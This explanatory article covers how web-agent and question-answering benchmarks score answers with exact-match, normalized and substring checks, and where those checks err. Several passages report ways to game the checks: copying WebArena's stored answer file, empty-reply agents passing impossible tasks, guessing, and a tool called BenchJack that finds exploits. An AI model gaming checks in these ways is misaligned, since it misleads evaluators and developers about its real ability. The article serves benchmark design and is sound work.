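# Exact-match and substring answer checks for web-browsing and question-answering agents

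## Answer checks and the two ways they err

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to operate a browser by reading pages, clicking and typing. If the user asked a question, the agent finishes by writing an answer. Researchers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. For questions, the task writers often store the right answer as a string, called the reference answer, and a few lines of code compare the agent's final answer with it. This comparison, called the answer check, returns pass or fail, or sometimes a score in between. Developers use the same kind of check on question-answering systems, and increasingly use it to train agents as well as to test them.

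### From question to verdict

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the best-known benchmarks for web agents. It has 812 tasks, which agents carry out on working imitations of an online shop, the shop's back office, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site, all filled with data from real sites. *We Scored 100% on AI Benchmarks Without Solving a Single Problem* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the stored record for task 0, which contains the task number, the instruction "What is the top-1 best-selling product in 2022" and, under the label exact_match, the reference answer "Quest Lumaflex Band".

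The agent works in the shop's administration panel. It can receive each page as a text outline in which every link and button has a number, and it replies with one action at a time. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) prints such an outline for a related task, finding the three best sellers of January 2023. The agent is on a product catalogue page, which has no sales figures, and the expert clicks the link marked Reports. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the remaining steps, which are to open the Bestsellers report, set the period to months, enter the first and last day of January, run the report and see that it returns three rows. For the 2022 question, the agent needs a different period and different dates, and only the top row. It gives the product name in that row as its answer and stops. The task counts as a success because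 this answer matches the expected string.

Suppose the agent had instead written "The best-selling product in 2022 was the Quest Lumaflex Band." This answer would fail exact match, which Zhou and colleagues define as accepting only answers identical to the reference. *AgentOccam* (2024), a paper on a web agent of that name, lists WebArena tasks where "The phone number is 4125785000" failed exact match because the reference was the bare number, and "778 m" failed because the reference had no space. Many checks normalize both strings before comparing them, for instance by lowercasing them. Normalization helps with small differences, but not when the agent puts the correct answer inside a whole sentence.

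Zhou and colleagues write the score as a function r(â, a*), where â is the agent's answer and a* is the reference. The score depends only on these two inputs, not on the clicks or the dates typed into the report form, so two runs that end in the same words get the same score even if their steps differed.

WebArena compares an agent's answer with a reference in one of three ways, which annotators chose for each task. Exact match requires the answer to equal the reference. The must_include rule, a required-substring check, passes any answer that contains the reference; for a task that asks for a customer's name and email address, both strings must appear. The fuzzy_match rule uses a language model to judge whether the answer and reference mean the same thing, which suits a question about walking and driving times, where "2h58min" and "2:58" are equally good.

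A verdict can also be wrong because the reference answer is poor. Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WebChoreArena*, describe a WebArena task that tells the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that the site cannot sort by rating and the category has too many products, so an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating failed. They report that about 20% of WebArena's tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors.

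### Why benchmarks compare strings

A person reading the answers would accept a correct one even if the agent surrounded it with extra words. But WebArena has 812 tasks, and testing several agents several times each produces a lot of answers to read. Two readers also will not always agree. Code gives the same verdict on the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. People still have to write the reference answers beforehand. In WebArena, two people annotated each question, and a third settled disagreements.

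Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, designed a benchmark with short answers so that they could be checked automatically. It has 466 questions for general assistants, many of which require web browsing, and each has one short answer. For example, one question asks for the enrolment count of a particular clinical trial on acne patients, and the reference answer is 90. The instructions tell the model to end with a marked final answer that is a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. After some normalization, this answer must match the reference almost exactly. Mialon and colleagues also considered human grading, which becomes less feasible as outputs get longer and harder, and grading by a language model, which relies on a model stronger than the one under test and introduces biases, such as a preference for whichever option comes first.

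*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer, and the agent under test must change orders or flight bookings while following the company's policy. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the final database equals the expected database and its messages contain certain strings, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a customer wants to know how much money two options would save, the agent's messages must include "54.04" and "41.64". Yao and colleagues call the rule fast to compute and faithful, but concede that a reward of 1 may not be sufficient for real success, since an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

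These answer checks and their errors are older than web agents. WebArena took exact match from research on question answering, including open-domain question answering, where a system answers general-knowledge questions, typically after a simple retrieval step. Zhou and colleagues distinguish WebArena's questions from those because an agent must usually work through several pages or a user's private records to answer them, for example to find when the user last bought shampoo.

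An answer check examines only the text that the agent returns, but many web tasks do not end in an answer. If the task is to post a question on a forum, WebArena's code visits the forum afterwards and looks for the post. If the task is to open a certain page, the code compares the final URL with the expected one. These checks use the same string functions as answer checks, but they apply them to a URL or to the state of a site, and they have their own problems. *AgentOccam* reports a shopping page that had two URLs, only one of which the check accepted.

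### Undeserved passes and undeserved failures

A false negative is a correct answer that the check rejects, such as the full sentence about the Quest Lumaflex Band. A false positive is a pass that the agent did not deserve, and it can arise in two distinct ways.

A required-substring check can pass a wrong answer. If task 0 used one, an agent could pass by naming ten products, including the right one, or by writing that the best seller was *not* the Quest Lumaflex Band. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes both cases in a checklist for benchmark designers.

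An agent can also give the right answer without doing the work. Wang and colleagues point out that WebArena keeps all its reference answers in a plain file on the same machine where the agent runs. A program that copies the answers from that file gets a perfect score on the string-matching tasks without visiting any pages. In a milder case, the dashboard of the shop's back office has a Bestsellers tab, and if the product at the top of that tab is also the best seller of 2022, an agent can copy the name without setting a date. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty replies on τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. It passed because some of the tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and an agent that does nothing leaves the database as it should be.

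The two kinds of false positive need different repairs. A stricter comparison can catch the list of ten products, but no comparison can catch the copied answer, because it is the same string that an honest agent would have produced. The designer has to hide the file, change the question or check the steps the agent took. Zhu and colleagues make a related distinction between outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity holds when a pass indicates that the agent accomplished the task, so a wrong answer that passes violates it. Task validity holds when an agent can accomplish the task only if it has the ability under test, so a shortcut to the right answer violates it.

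The meaning of a published error rate also depends on what the reviewer checked. A reviewer who marks only whether answers are right will count fewer false positives than one who also checks how the agent found them. A reviewer who rereads only the failures, as Gan and colleagues did, can measure false negatives but not false positives.

### What the errors do to a score

Let s be the true success rate, meaning the share of tasks on which the agent reaches the right answer by doing the work. Let β be the false-negative rate, the share of those successes that the check rejects, and α the false-positive rate, the share of the remaining runs that the check accepts. Then

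observed pass rate = s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α

The first term counts the deserved passes that survive the check and the second counts the undeserved ones that slip through.

Suppose α = 0.05 and β = 0.15. These values are illustrative, but the second is plausible, since in the audit by Gan and colleagues the automatic evaluator missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes that human reviewers confirmed. An agent with s = 0.40 that attempts 2,000 tasks succeeds on 800, of which the check passes 680, and fails on 1,200, of which the check passes 60. The 740 passes give an observed rate of 0.37. This is three percentage points too low, which most leaderboard readers could accept, and about one pass in twelve is false.

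A much weaker agent, with s = 0.05, succeeds on 100 of the 2,000 tasks, and the check passes 85 of those. It fails on the other 1,900, and the check wrongly passes 95 of those. The observed rate is 0.09, nearly double the true rate. More than half of the passes are false, so anyone who reads the passing runs to learn how this agent solves tasks would mostly be reading failures.

| True success rate | Deserved passes | False passes | Observed pass rate | False share of passes |
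|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0425 | 0.0475 | 0.09 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 1% |

The check can produce a false positive only on a wrong answer and a false negative only on a correct one. False positives therefore distort the scores of weak agents most, because those agents give many wrong answers, and false negatives distort the scores of strong agents most. With false-positive rate α and false-negative rate β, the errors cancel when true accuracy s = α/(α + β), which is 0.25 here, and the score is then right by accident. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the same relation for language models acting as graders. With a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, the raw score is too high for any agent whose true accuracy is below 0.75 and too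 low for any agent above it.

WebArena scores have moved along this curve, from 14.41% of tasks for the best agent in the 2023 paper to 74.34% (594 of 799 tasks) for a system on Steel.dev's current leaderboard. At the old level, a lenient check could inflate an agent's score considerably. At the new level, wrongly rejected answers are probably the larger worry because they cap the score. With β = 0.15, an agent that did everything right would score 0.85. Miyai and colleagues similarly observe that WebArena's annotation errors mattered little while agents performed poorly but matter more as agents improve.

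These errors also shrink the measured gaps between agents. In the example, each true difference is multiplied by 1 − α − β, or 0.80, so the 35-point gap between the two agents appears as 28 points. The agents' ranking stays the same as long as α and β are the same for both, but they may not be. Exact match rejects fewer correct answers from an agent that answers in two words than from one that writes sentences. On a substring check, an agent that lists candidates has a higher α than one that gives a single name. Two equally able agents can therefore score several points apart only because they phrase their answers differently.

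If the error rates have been measured, the formula can be solved for s: s = (observed pass rate − α)/(1 − α − β). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For the stronger agent above, it gives (0.37 − 0.05)/0.80, which is 0.40 again. Measuring the error rates requires a sample of answers graded by hand, and the sample should come from that same agent, for the reason just given.

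In a test, α and β only make the score less accurate. They do more harm when the check supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Wang and colleagues note that benchmark scores are now used this way. An agent is usually weak at the start of training. At s = 0.05, 95 of every 180 rewards in the example go to runs that did not deserve one, and each makes the agent slightly more likely to repeat what the check wrongly accepted. Training can therefore raise the false-positive rate, so the rate is no longer constant.

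## Exact match and normalization

Normalized exact match applies the same normalizer function N to the answer â and the reference a*, and passes the answer only if N(â) = N(a*). Benchmarks use different normalizers, so an answer that passes on one can fail on another, even though both metrics are called "exact match".

Some researchers also use the name "exact match" for a looser rule. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports "normalized string exact match" on four question-answering datasets, but its metric also accepts substring matches. In Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK government's AI Security Institute, the `match` function checks by default whether the output ends with the reference answer, and it requires the two to be equal only if the developer sets an option.

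### The SQuAD rule

The normalizer that other projects copy most often comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system answers questions about passages from Wikipedia. The official script, which Hugging Face hosts, takes four steps in a fixed order:

1. It lowercases the string.
2. It deletes every punctuation mark and puts nothing in its place.
3. It replaces the words "a", "an" and "the" with a space.
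4. It reduces each run of spaces to one and trims the ends.

Normalization lowercases the answer "The Quest Lumaflex Band.", then removes the full stop and then the article, leaving "quest lumaflex band". The reference "Quest Lumaflex Band" normalizes to the same string, so the answer passes. This rule is still in use; *BOS Summary* (2026) applies it to QuAC, a dataset of questions that people asked in a dialogue about a text.

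The second step, the most drastic, deletes the 32 characters in Python's built-in punctuation list, including the dollar sign, percent sign, decimal point and hyphen. The list omits the euro sign and the longer minus sign that typeset pages use, so "$5" becomes "5" but "€5" is unchanged. If the reference is "-5" with a hyphen and the agent copies "−5" with a minus sign from a web page, the reference becomes "5" while the answer stays "−5", so a correct answer fails.

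### WebArena's cleaning

The WebArena paper describes no normalizer, but the released code cleans both strings slightly. It trims spaces from both ends, removes one pair of enclosing quotation marks and lowercases the rest. It keeps articles, punctuation and spaces inside the answer, so "Quest Lumaflex Band." with a full stop fails, as did the "778 m" that *AgentOccam* reports.

Miyai and colleagues kept WebArena's three matching rules for WebChoreArena, but a rule can change when someone rewrites the code. The exact_match check in GitLink's copy of agbenchmark, an agent test harness that includes some WebArena tasks, compares strings without cleaning them first. If the reference answer capitalizes a product name, an agent that writes it in lowercase would pass under WebArena's own code but fail under this version.

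### GAIA's three branches

GAIA's scorer looks at the reference answer first and picks a comparison to suit it. Hugging Face hosts the code beside the leaderboard.

If Python can convert the reference to a number, the scorer removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and tries to convert it too. If the reference is 90, the answers "90", "90.0" and "$90" all pass. "90 patients" fails because Python cannot convert it, so the scorer sets the answer to infinity, which doesn't match any ordinary reference.

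If the reference is not a number and contains a comma or a semicolon, the scorer treats it as a list. It splits the reference and the answer at those marks, fails the answer if the lists differ in length, and otherwise compares the items in order. It compares numerical items as numbers. For other items it removes spaces and ignores case but keeps punctuation, so "St. Louis" and "St Louis" do not match inside a list.

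Any other reference answer goes to the string branch, which removes spaces and punctuation and converts letters to lowercase. A comment in the code explains that spaces are removed so that "sea gull" matches "seagull". The branch keeps articles, so "The Beatles" does not match "Beatles".

The scorer chooses a branch based on how the annotator wrote the reference. In Hazy Research's *test_gaia_eval*, a set of test cases for a reimplementation of the scorer, the answer "$1,000" passes against the reference "1000". The answer "1000" fails against the reference "$1,000", however, because the scorer reads the comma as separating two list items and the answer has only one.

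One GAIA question that Steel.dev quotes asks for an astronaut's surname and a number of minutes, separated by a semicolon, with commas as thousands separators. The scorer splits an answer in that form, such as "Smith; 5,876", at both the semicolon and the comma, which gives three items. If the annotator stored the number without its comma, the reference answer has only two items, and the agent fails because it followed the instruction.

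Python converts the words "infinity" and "nan" (short for "not a number") to numerical values, which can cause scoring errors. If a reference answer were "Infinity", every answer that Python could not convert to a number would pass, because the scorer sets those answers to infinity. If the reference were "Nan", a province of Thailand, even the right answer would fail, because "not a number" is not equal to itself in Python. These cases follow from the code, and a benchmark designer can avoid them by checking the reference answers.

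### Classes and collisions

Exact match with normalization passes an answer if the normalizer turns the answer and the reference into the same string. It produces a false negative when a correct answer normalizes to a different string from the reference, and a false positive when a wrong answer normalizes to the same string. Two answers with different meanings that normalize to the same string are called a collision.

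If a designer replaces N with a coarser normalizer, one that merges whole classes of the old one, K can only grow. Every answer that passed before still passes, so the new rule cannot add false negatives, but it can add collisions. The SQuAD rule is coarser than WebArena's cleaning in this sense. Neither the SQuAD rule nor GAIA's string branch is coarser than the other, because the SQuAD rule merges "The Beatles" with "Beatles" but not "sea gull" with "seagull", while GAIA's string branch merges the second pair but not the first.

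| Reference | Agent's answer | Same meaning? | WebArena | SQuAD rule | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest Lumaflex Band | quest lumaflex band. | yes | fail | pass | pass |
| Beatles | The Beatles | yes | fail | pass | fail |
| seagull | sea gull | yes | fail | fail | pass |
| 80 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | yes | fail | fail | fail |
| $1.5 million | $15 million | no | fail | pass | pass |
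| -5 | 5 | no | fail | pass | fail |
| 1/11/2020 | 11/1/2020 | no | fail | pass | pass |
| vitamin A | vitamin | no | fail | pass | fail |

WebArena's check passes no wrong answers in the table, but it also rejects every correct variant. Under the SQuAD rule, "$1.5 million" and "$15 million" both become "15 million" because the rule removes dollar signs and decimal points. GAIA's number branch would distinguish 1.5 from 15, but the word "million" sends the reference to the string branch, where both amounts become "15million". For the same reason, GAIA distinguishes "-5" from "5" but not "-5 °C" from "5 °C". The two dates match because removing their slashes turns both into "1112020".

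The last row comes from *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian. It used the SQuAD rule, whose third step removes English articles and so deletes the "A" in "vitamin A". As a result, "vitamin A" and "vitamin" counted as an exact match. The problem could affect the 67 of 911 reference answers that contain a standalone "a", but a false pass occurs only if the model leaves the letter out or adds one. Future releases of the script will drop the article step.

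GAIA's own code had a collision of this kind until 3 November 2023, according to the commit history at Hugging Face (2023). The older scorer, whose normalizer was marked "From QuAC", deleted the punctuation from each word before trying to convert it to a number. As a result, "1.5" became "15" and then "15.0", the same result as for "15". gregmialz's change, *Update scorer.py*, replaced this code with the three branches, which convert a bare number with its decimal point intact.

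Normalization can also delete an entire answer. The SQuAD rule reduces the grades "A", "A+" and "A-" to empty strings, along with a lone question mark. An agent that returned an empty answer would be marked correct if the reference were any of these three grades. Empty strings matter more in SQuAD 2.0, a later version with questions that cannot be answered from the passage, because the reference for those questions is empty. *SAGE-QA* (2026) therefore records whether a model declined to answer before normalizing the answer, so that an answer emptied by normalization does not count as a refusal.

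Normalization can merge terms that mean different things, a problem that arose earlier in search engines. *A Survey on Information Retrieval, Text Categorization, and Web Crawling* (2012) describes normalization as the creation of equivalence classes, and gives the example of a user who searches for a company named C.A.T and gets documents about cats. Even lowercasing can merge different answers. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* reports that when a question asked for the biggest producer of tungsten, human assessors accepted "China" but not "china". The SQuAD rule also turns both "The Who", the band, and "WHO", the health agency, into "who".

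Other projects delete less, which removes some collisions and leaves others:

- *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extracting information from web pages, recommends stripping only the punctuation around a string. The decimal point in "$1.5 million" survives, but a minus sign stands at the edge of its string and still goes.
- VisualQA's *Results Format Overview*, for a benchmark of questions about images, keeps decimal points, and keeps apostrophes so that "girl's" does not turn into "girls". It replaces most other punctuation with a space, which again loses the minus sign.
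- *GISA* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking agents, converts percentages to decimals, so "5%" becomes 0.05 and no longer matches 5. Under GAIA's number branch "5%" passes against 5 and fails against 0.05.
- *XDomainBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, removes little more than extra spaces, enclosing quotation marks and a leading "Answer:". Its designers want to keep "hidden intelligence" out of the scorer.

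The choice of normalization rules should depend on the benchmark's answers. Deleting hyphens does little harm to people's names, but it can remove the minus signs from temperatures. Before running any agents, a designer can test a rule by applying it to all the reference answers and to plausible wrong answers, then looking for pairs that become identical.

### What rewriting characters cannot repair

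None of the rules above makes "80 minutes" match "1 hour 20 minutes". To match them, the code would have to convert hours to minutes and compare values, as in typed matching. Deleting or replacing characters works only when two correct answers differ in a regular way in how they are written, and many pairs of correct answers differ in other ways.

Small gaps like these have been documented for years. *Quasar* (2017), a pair of question-answering datasets, notes that the rule penalized human testers who entered "0" when the reference was "zero". VisualQA's normalizer turns number words into digits, which would make those two answers match. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark that rejected both "5 dollars" and "$5.00" when the reference was "$5". The SQuAD rule would also have rejected both. It turns "$5.00" into "500", which doesn't match "$5" but would match "$500".

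*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) rephrased 33 answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, without changing their meaning. Exact match with normalization rejected all 33. Because the variants were deliberate, this result doesn't estimate the rejection rate for ordinary agents, but it does show that normalization corrects for little of this kind of variation.

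*PoTRE* (2026), a paper on combining different styles of reasoning, examined answers that exact match had rejected but a model grader had accepted. Some gave the same quantity in another form, such as 7/5 for 1.4. Others had extra words, such as "Option I" for "I". In one case, the reference was "Fungal infection" and the model had answered "Aspergillosis", a specific fungal infection.

Normalization cannot capture one-way implication, because the test N(x) = N(y) is symmetric. In the aspergillosis case, a grader may want to accept "Aspergillosis" when the reference is "Fungal infection", since the specific answer implies the general one, but it should not accept "Fungal infection" when the reference is "Aspergillosis". Any normalizer that accepts the first must also accept the second. The same problem arises with dates and places. "18 May 2022" implies "May 2022", and a street address in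 Lyon implies "Lyon", but the reverse implications do not hold.

Normalization also cannot handle approximate numbers, because normalized answers are compared for equality. If 1.00 matches 1.04 and 1.04 matches 1.08, then 1.00 must also match 1.08, and repeating this step would eventually make all numbers match. *XDomainBench* therefore uses a separate numerical tolerance test that measures an answer's distance from the reference.

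Deleting a fixed list of words and characters cannot reduce "The capital is Paris, France" to "Paris". Hazy Research's test cases include this answer, and the code passes it to a model grader when exact match fails. Benchmarks more often tell the agent to answer in a few words, and Zhu and colleagues count ignoring such an instruction as a real failure by the agent. If the benchmark never stated the format, the check is at fault. Zhu and colleagues cite Kydlíček and Gandenberger, who found that unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

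### Several accepted answers

Another remedy is to store more references without changing N. The SQuAD script compares the prediction with each stored answer and keeps the best score, so a prediction passes if it matches any of them. The accepted set is then the union K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ … of the references' classes. This handles synonyms and aliases, which normalization cannot. It can also handle the fungal infection example, because the annotator can list "Aspergillosis" as an answer to one question without making the two terms equal everywhere.

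TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, supply aliases for their answers. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) scores predictions on both against the best-matching alias. *IfQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about counterfactual situations, adds other names for entities and a standard form for dates, such as "May 18, 2022". For numbers it adds only one form, using the unit in the source passage, because there are too many ways to write them all. Five billion, for example, is also "5,000 million" and "5,000,000 thousand".

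Normalization mostly takes human labour. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies language models by their one-word answers, so it had to decide when two answers were the same. It compiled a map of spelling variants for each category, starting from a scan for similar strings, and four reviewers went through the categories. They had to keep "serenity" apart from "serendipity" and "pine" from "pineapple", which look alike but mean different things. Those were single words, whereas a web benchmark has to do the same for product names, addresses and prices.

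Each added reference can also let wrong answers pass. If the list for John F. Kennedy includes "Kennedy", an agent that confuses him with his brother Robert passes by giving only the surname. People who answer the same question independently may also disagree about more than wording. In QuAC, some annotators give an answer where others say the text contains none. According to *BOS Summary*, the scorer treats a question as unanswerable if at least half of its references say so, and otherwise removes the references that call it unanswerable. Without that rule, a model could pass either by answering or by declining.

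The web benchmarks make little use of alternative reference answers. GAIA's scorer takes a single reference string. In the agbenchmark version of WebArena's task format, exact_match also takes only one string. The other two rules accept lists, but the agent's answer must match every item, so adding a second entry makes the task harder. An annotator who knows two good answers to a WebArena question has to choose one or switch to a looser rule.

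### Can exact match pass a wrong answer?

People often assume that exact match may reject good answers but never accepts bad ones. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* calls exact match "the natural floor on string-value correctness". If this were right, readers could treat an exact-match score as a minimum for the true accuracy.

A normalizer that merges different answers breaks the guarantee that the exact-match score is a lower bound on accuracy. These collisions probably add little to the scores of honest agents, since a wrong answer would have to normalize to the same string as the reference by chance, and most wrong answers name a different product or person. Numbers are an exception because misplaced decimal points and lost minus signs are ordinary mistakes, and the SQuAD rule removes the punctuation that would reveal them. Without normalization there are no collisions, and the score would be a lower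 bound if the references were right and a correct string were all that mattered.

Guesses also matter if the score is meant to measure whether the agent did the work. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess matches the reference half the time under any normalizer. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are yes-or-no questions, and an agent fails equally often on all kinds of task but always guesses on these when it fails, guessing alone gives a false-positive rate of 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. Answers that are small counts are almost as easy to guess. Zhu and colleagues recommend making the reference too complex to guess. They give this advice for substring matching, but it is just as important for exact match. A reference such as "Quest Lumaflex Band" protects well against guessing, since an agent is unlikely to produce that string without having seen it.

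Wrong reference answers cause scoring errors under any matching rule. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) found pervasive label errors in current benchmarks and argues that they hide failures that models still make. Under exact match, a wrong reference rejects every agent that answers correctly and passes one that repeats the annotator's mistake. For example, if the annotator read the first row of a table that the site had not sorted by sales, a careless agent may well read the same row. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, repaired evaluations that did not fit their instructions, and replaced substring matching with typed comparison.

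The GAIA leaderboard lists a system from June 2026 at 93.36% on the test set, which has about 300 questions, so it failed roughly 20. If the reference answers to five of those questions were wrong, a quarter of its apparent failures could be correct answers. A later system, however accurate, could reach 100% only by giving the same five wrong answers, so a perfect score would be a reason to suspect that it had seen the reference answers.

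## Required substrings

A required-substring check passes an answer if the reference occurs anywhere inside it. If the reference is "Quest Lumaflex Band", the bare name, a full sentence containing it and a three-page sales report that mentions it once all pass.

### What the check requires

A task can have several required strings, r₁ to rₖ. With a normalizer N, the answer â passes if N(rᵢ) occurs in N(â) for every i from 1 to k. Code often computes this by scoring each string 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, then multiplying the scores, so a single missing string makes the product 0.

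"Occurs" can mean two things. Under character containment, the reference only has to appear as an unbroken run of characters, even in the middle of a word. After lowercasing, "Paris" occurs in "In comparison, Lyon is small" because "comparison" contains "paris". Whole-word containment splits the answer into words first and accepts the reference only if it equals one of them, or several in a row, so the sentence about Lyon fails. The difference matters most for short references. Character containment finds "no" in "I don't know" and "available" in "unavailable".

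Whole-word containment also depends on how the code splits words. Many programs use regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns, which place a word boundary wherever a letter or digit meets a space or punctuation mark. Under that rule, a check for "2" wrongly accepts "2.5", and a check for "5" wrongly accepts "-5". A splitter that keeps decimals together avoids the first error, but if it also keeps "7km" together, that correct answer fails against the reference "7".

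When a task has several required strings, the check ignores their order and what each one refers to. Suppose a task asks how many of a customer's orders were cancelled and how many were completed, and the references are "2" and "5". An agent that swaps them and answers "5 cancelled, 2 completed" passes. One occurrence can also satisfy two references. If both numbers are 3, an answer with a single "3" passes.

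Empty references are more dangerous here than under exact match because every text contains the empty string. The SQuAD rule reduces the grade "A+" to an empty string, so if a designer combined that rule with containment, any answer to a question whose reference is "A+" would pass. A task with no required strings also accepts any text. Zhu and colleagues point to such tasks in τ-bench, where only the database state then determines the result.

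Zhu and colleagues call this check substring matching, while papers on question answering often call it "contains" or "cover exact match". Arize, which makes evaluation software, also calls its version "contains". In question answering, the agent usually needs to give only one of the stored aliases, whereas WebArena's must_include and τ-bench's required outputs require every string on the list. Some versions combine the two rules. In OpenJarvis' scorer for WebChoreArena, documented in *webchorearena_scorer*, must_include supports alternatives separated by an "OR" marker, so an annotator can accept either of two spellings for one fact and still require a second fact.

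### WebArena's must_include

For some tasks, WebArena's code is stricter than a plain search for the reference. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, examined it with BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to find ways of cheating on benchmarks. Together with the cleaning step that must_include shares with exact match, their account gives this procedure:

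1. The code cleans the answer and the required string, which puts both in lowercase.
2. If the task has exactly one required string, and that string is a single short word such as "0" or "yes", the code splits the answer into words. It does this with word_tokenize, a function from the Python language library NLTK, and passes the answer only if one of the words equals the reference.
3. In other cases, the code looks for the required string as a run of characters anywhere in the answer.
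4. If the task has several required strings, the code checks each one, and the answer must contain them all.

The second step guards against matching a number inside a longer number. If a task asks how many reviews mention a defect and the reference is "0", the answer "10 reviews" splits into "10" and "reviews" and fails because neither equals "0". Character containment would have passed it, along with any answer containing 20, 305 or 2000.

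Wang and colleagues quote the condition for word splitting as `len(value) == 1`, where `value` is the list of required strings. They quote it from a copy of the code that they had already patched against other exploits, but they also mention the word splitter when describing the original. The condition counts the entries in the list, so adding a second required string turns off word splitting for both. In the example with cancelled and completed orders, "12 cancelled, 15 completed" passes against "2" and "5", although both numbers are wrong.

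A two-word product name needs the ordinary search because it can never equal a single word of the answer. But the code could choose the type of search separately for each required string. The guard would then also cover tasks with two short numbers, which have twice as many chances of an accidental match.

The WebArena harness, as OpenJarvis documents it, multiplies the score for the answer by scores for the final URL and the page content, so an agent that gives the right words can still fail if it ends on the wrong page. Wang and colleagues count 335 of WebArena's 812 tasks in which string matching alone decides the result, so no other test can catch a false positive on those tasks.

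### Why designers choose inclusion

*Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025), a report on a web agent from the French company H, counts 176 must_include tasks in WebArena, more than a fifth of the benchmark, and only 45 exact-match tasks.

The main reason to use inclusion is that language models tend to answer in sentences. Exact match requires telling the agent not to do this. When Miyai and colleagues used exact match in WebChoreArena, they added instructions such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words." An agent that finds the right answer but ignores this instruction fails. Inclusion makes the instruction unnecessary, so the score depends less on how well the agent follows formatting rules.

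Such an instruction would not work in τ-bench, because the agent is talking to a customer, and a customer who asks how much two options would save needs more than the bare string "54.04". Zhu and colleagues credit both τ-bench and WebArena with tolerating redundant words. They note that τ-bench keeps its required strings minimal, so the agent can phrase the rest freely.

Human graders have followed a similar rule. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote *Assessor Instructions* for the people judging answers at TREC-8, a 1999 evaluation of search systems. The instructions tell assessors to accept a string that contains the answer plus supporting text or "miscellaneous other stuff", but to probably reject it if the other text interferes with recognizing the answer. A substring check can apply only the first part of this rule.

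Checking for inclusion fixes only false negatives caused by extra words. Of the two failures from *AgentOccam*, "The phone number is 4125785000" would now pass, but "778 m" would still fail against "778m". A phone number with hyphens would also fail, as would "1 hour 20 minutes" against "80 minutes".

Designers can reduce these failures by shortening the required string. Every answer that contains "Quest Lumaflex Band" also contains "Lumaflex", so switching to the shorter string cannot make a passing answer fail. An answer such as "the Lumaflex band from Quest" would now pass, but so would one that named a different product with "Lumaflex" in its name. The designer has to know the shop's catalogue to tell whether the shorter string is safe.

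A substring check is the right test when the wording itself is required. Arize gives the example of a support chatbot that must include a certain legal phrase in every response. In a question-answering task, the string is only evidence that the agent asserted the right answer, since an agent can write the string without asserting it.

### Hard cases

Whole-word matching can make the check stricter. So can a forbidden-string rule, which fails an answer if it contains any string from a second list, such as a likely wrong answer. In the table below, the first, second and fifth answers respond to a question about the capital of France. The third and fourth respond to a question about the cost of order 18, which was $40.

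| Case | Agent's answer | Character containment | Whole-word containment | Would forbidden strings help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | It is not Paris. | pass | pass | only for listed phrasings |
| Retraction | Paris. Correction: it is Lyon. | pass | pass | if the list has "Lyon" |
| Wrong entity | Order 17 cost $40 and order 18 cost $65. | pass | pass | if the list has "65" |
| Longer number | It cost $140. | pass | fail | no, too many numbers to list |
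| False addition | Paris, which has 90 million inhabitants. | pass | pass | if the list has that claim |

A check that requires "Paris" will pass the answer "It is not Paris", even if it matches whole words. Zhu and colleagues mark both WebArena and τ-bench as not handling negation. A designer could forbid "not Paris", but "Paris is not the capital" and "anywhere but Paris" would still pass. Forbidding "not" would catch the first of these, but it would also fail the correct answer "Paris, not Lyon". If the rule matched characters rather than whole words, it would also fail correct answers containing words like "notebook". Whole-word matching helps only when the negation is a prefix, because it does not find "available" in "unavailable".

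A substring check can pass an answer that the agent later retracts. If the required string is "Paris", an agent that answers Paris and then changes its answer to Lyon still passes. Forbidding "Lyon" fixes this case because Lyon is an easy wrong answer to guess, but it also fails the correct answer "Paris, not Lyon". A better fix is to require a marked final answer, as GAIA does, and ignore everything before it. In τ-bench, the problem can arise anywhere in the conversation because the check covers all the agent's messages to the customer. If the agent tells the customer that the saving is $54.04 and later corrects it to $60, the messages still contain the required string, "54.04".

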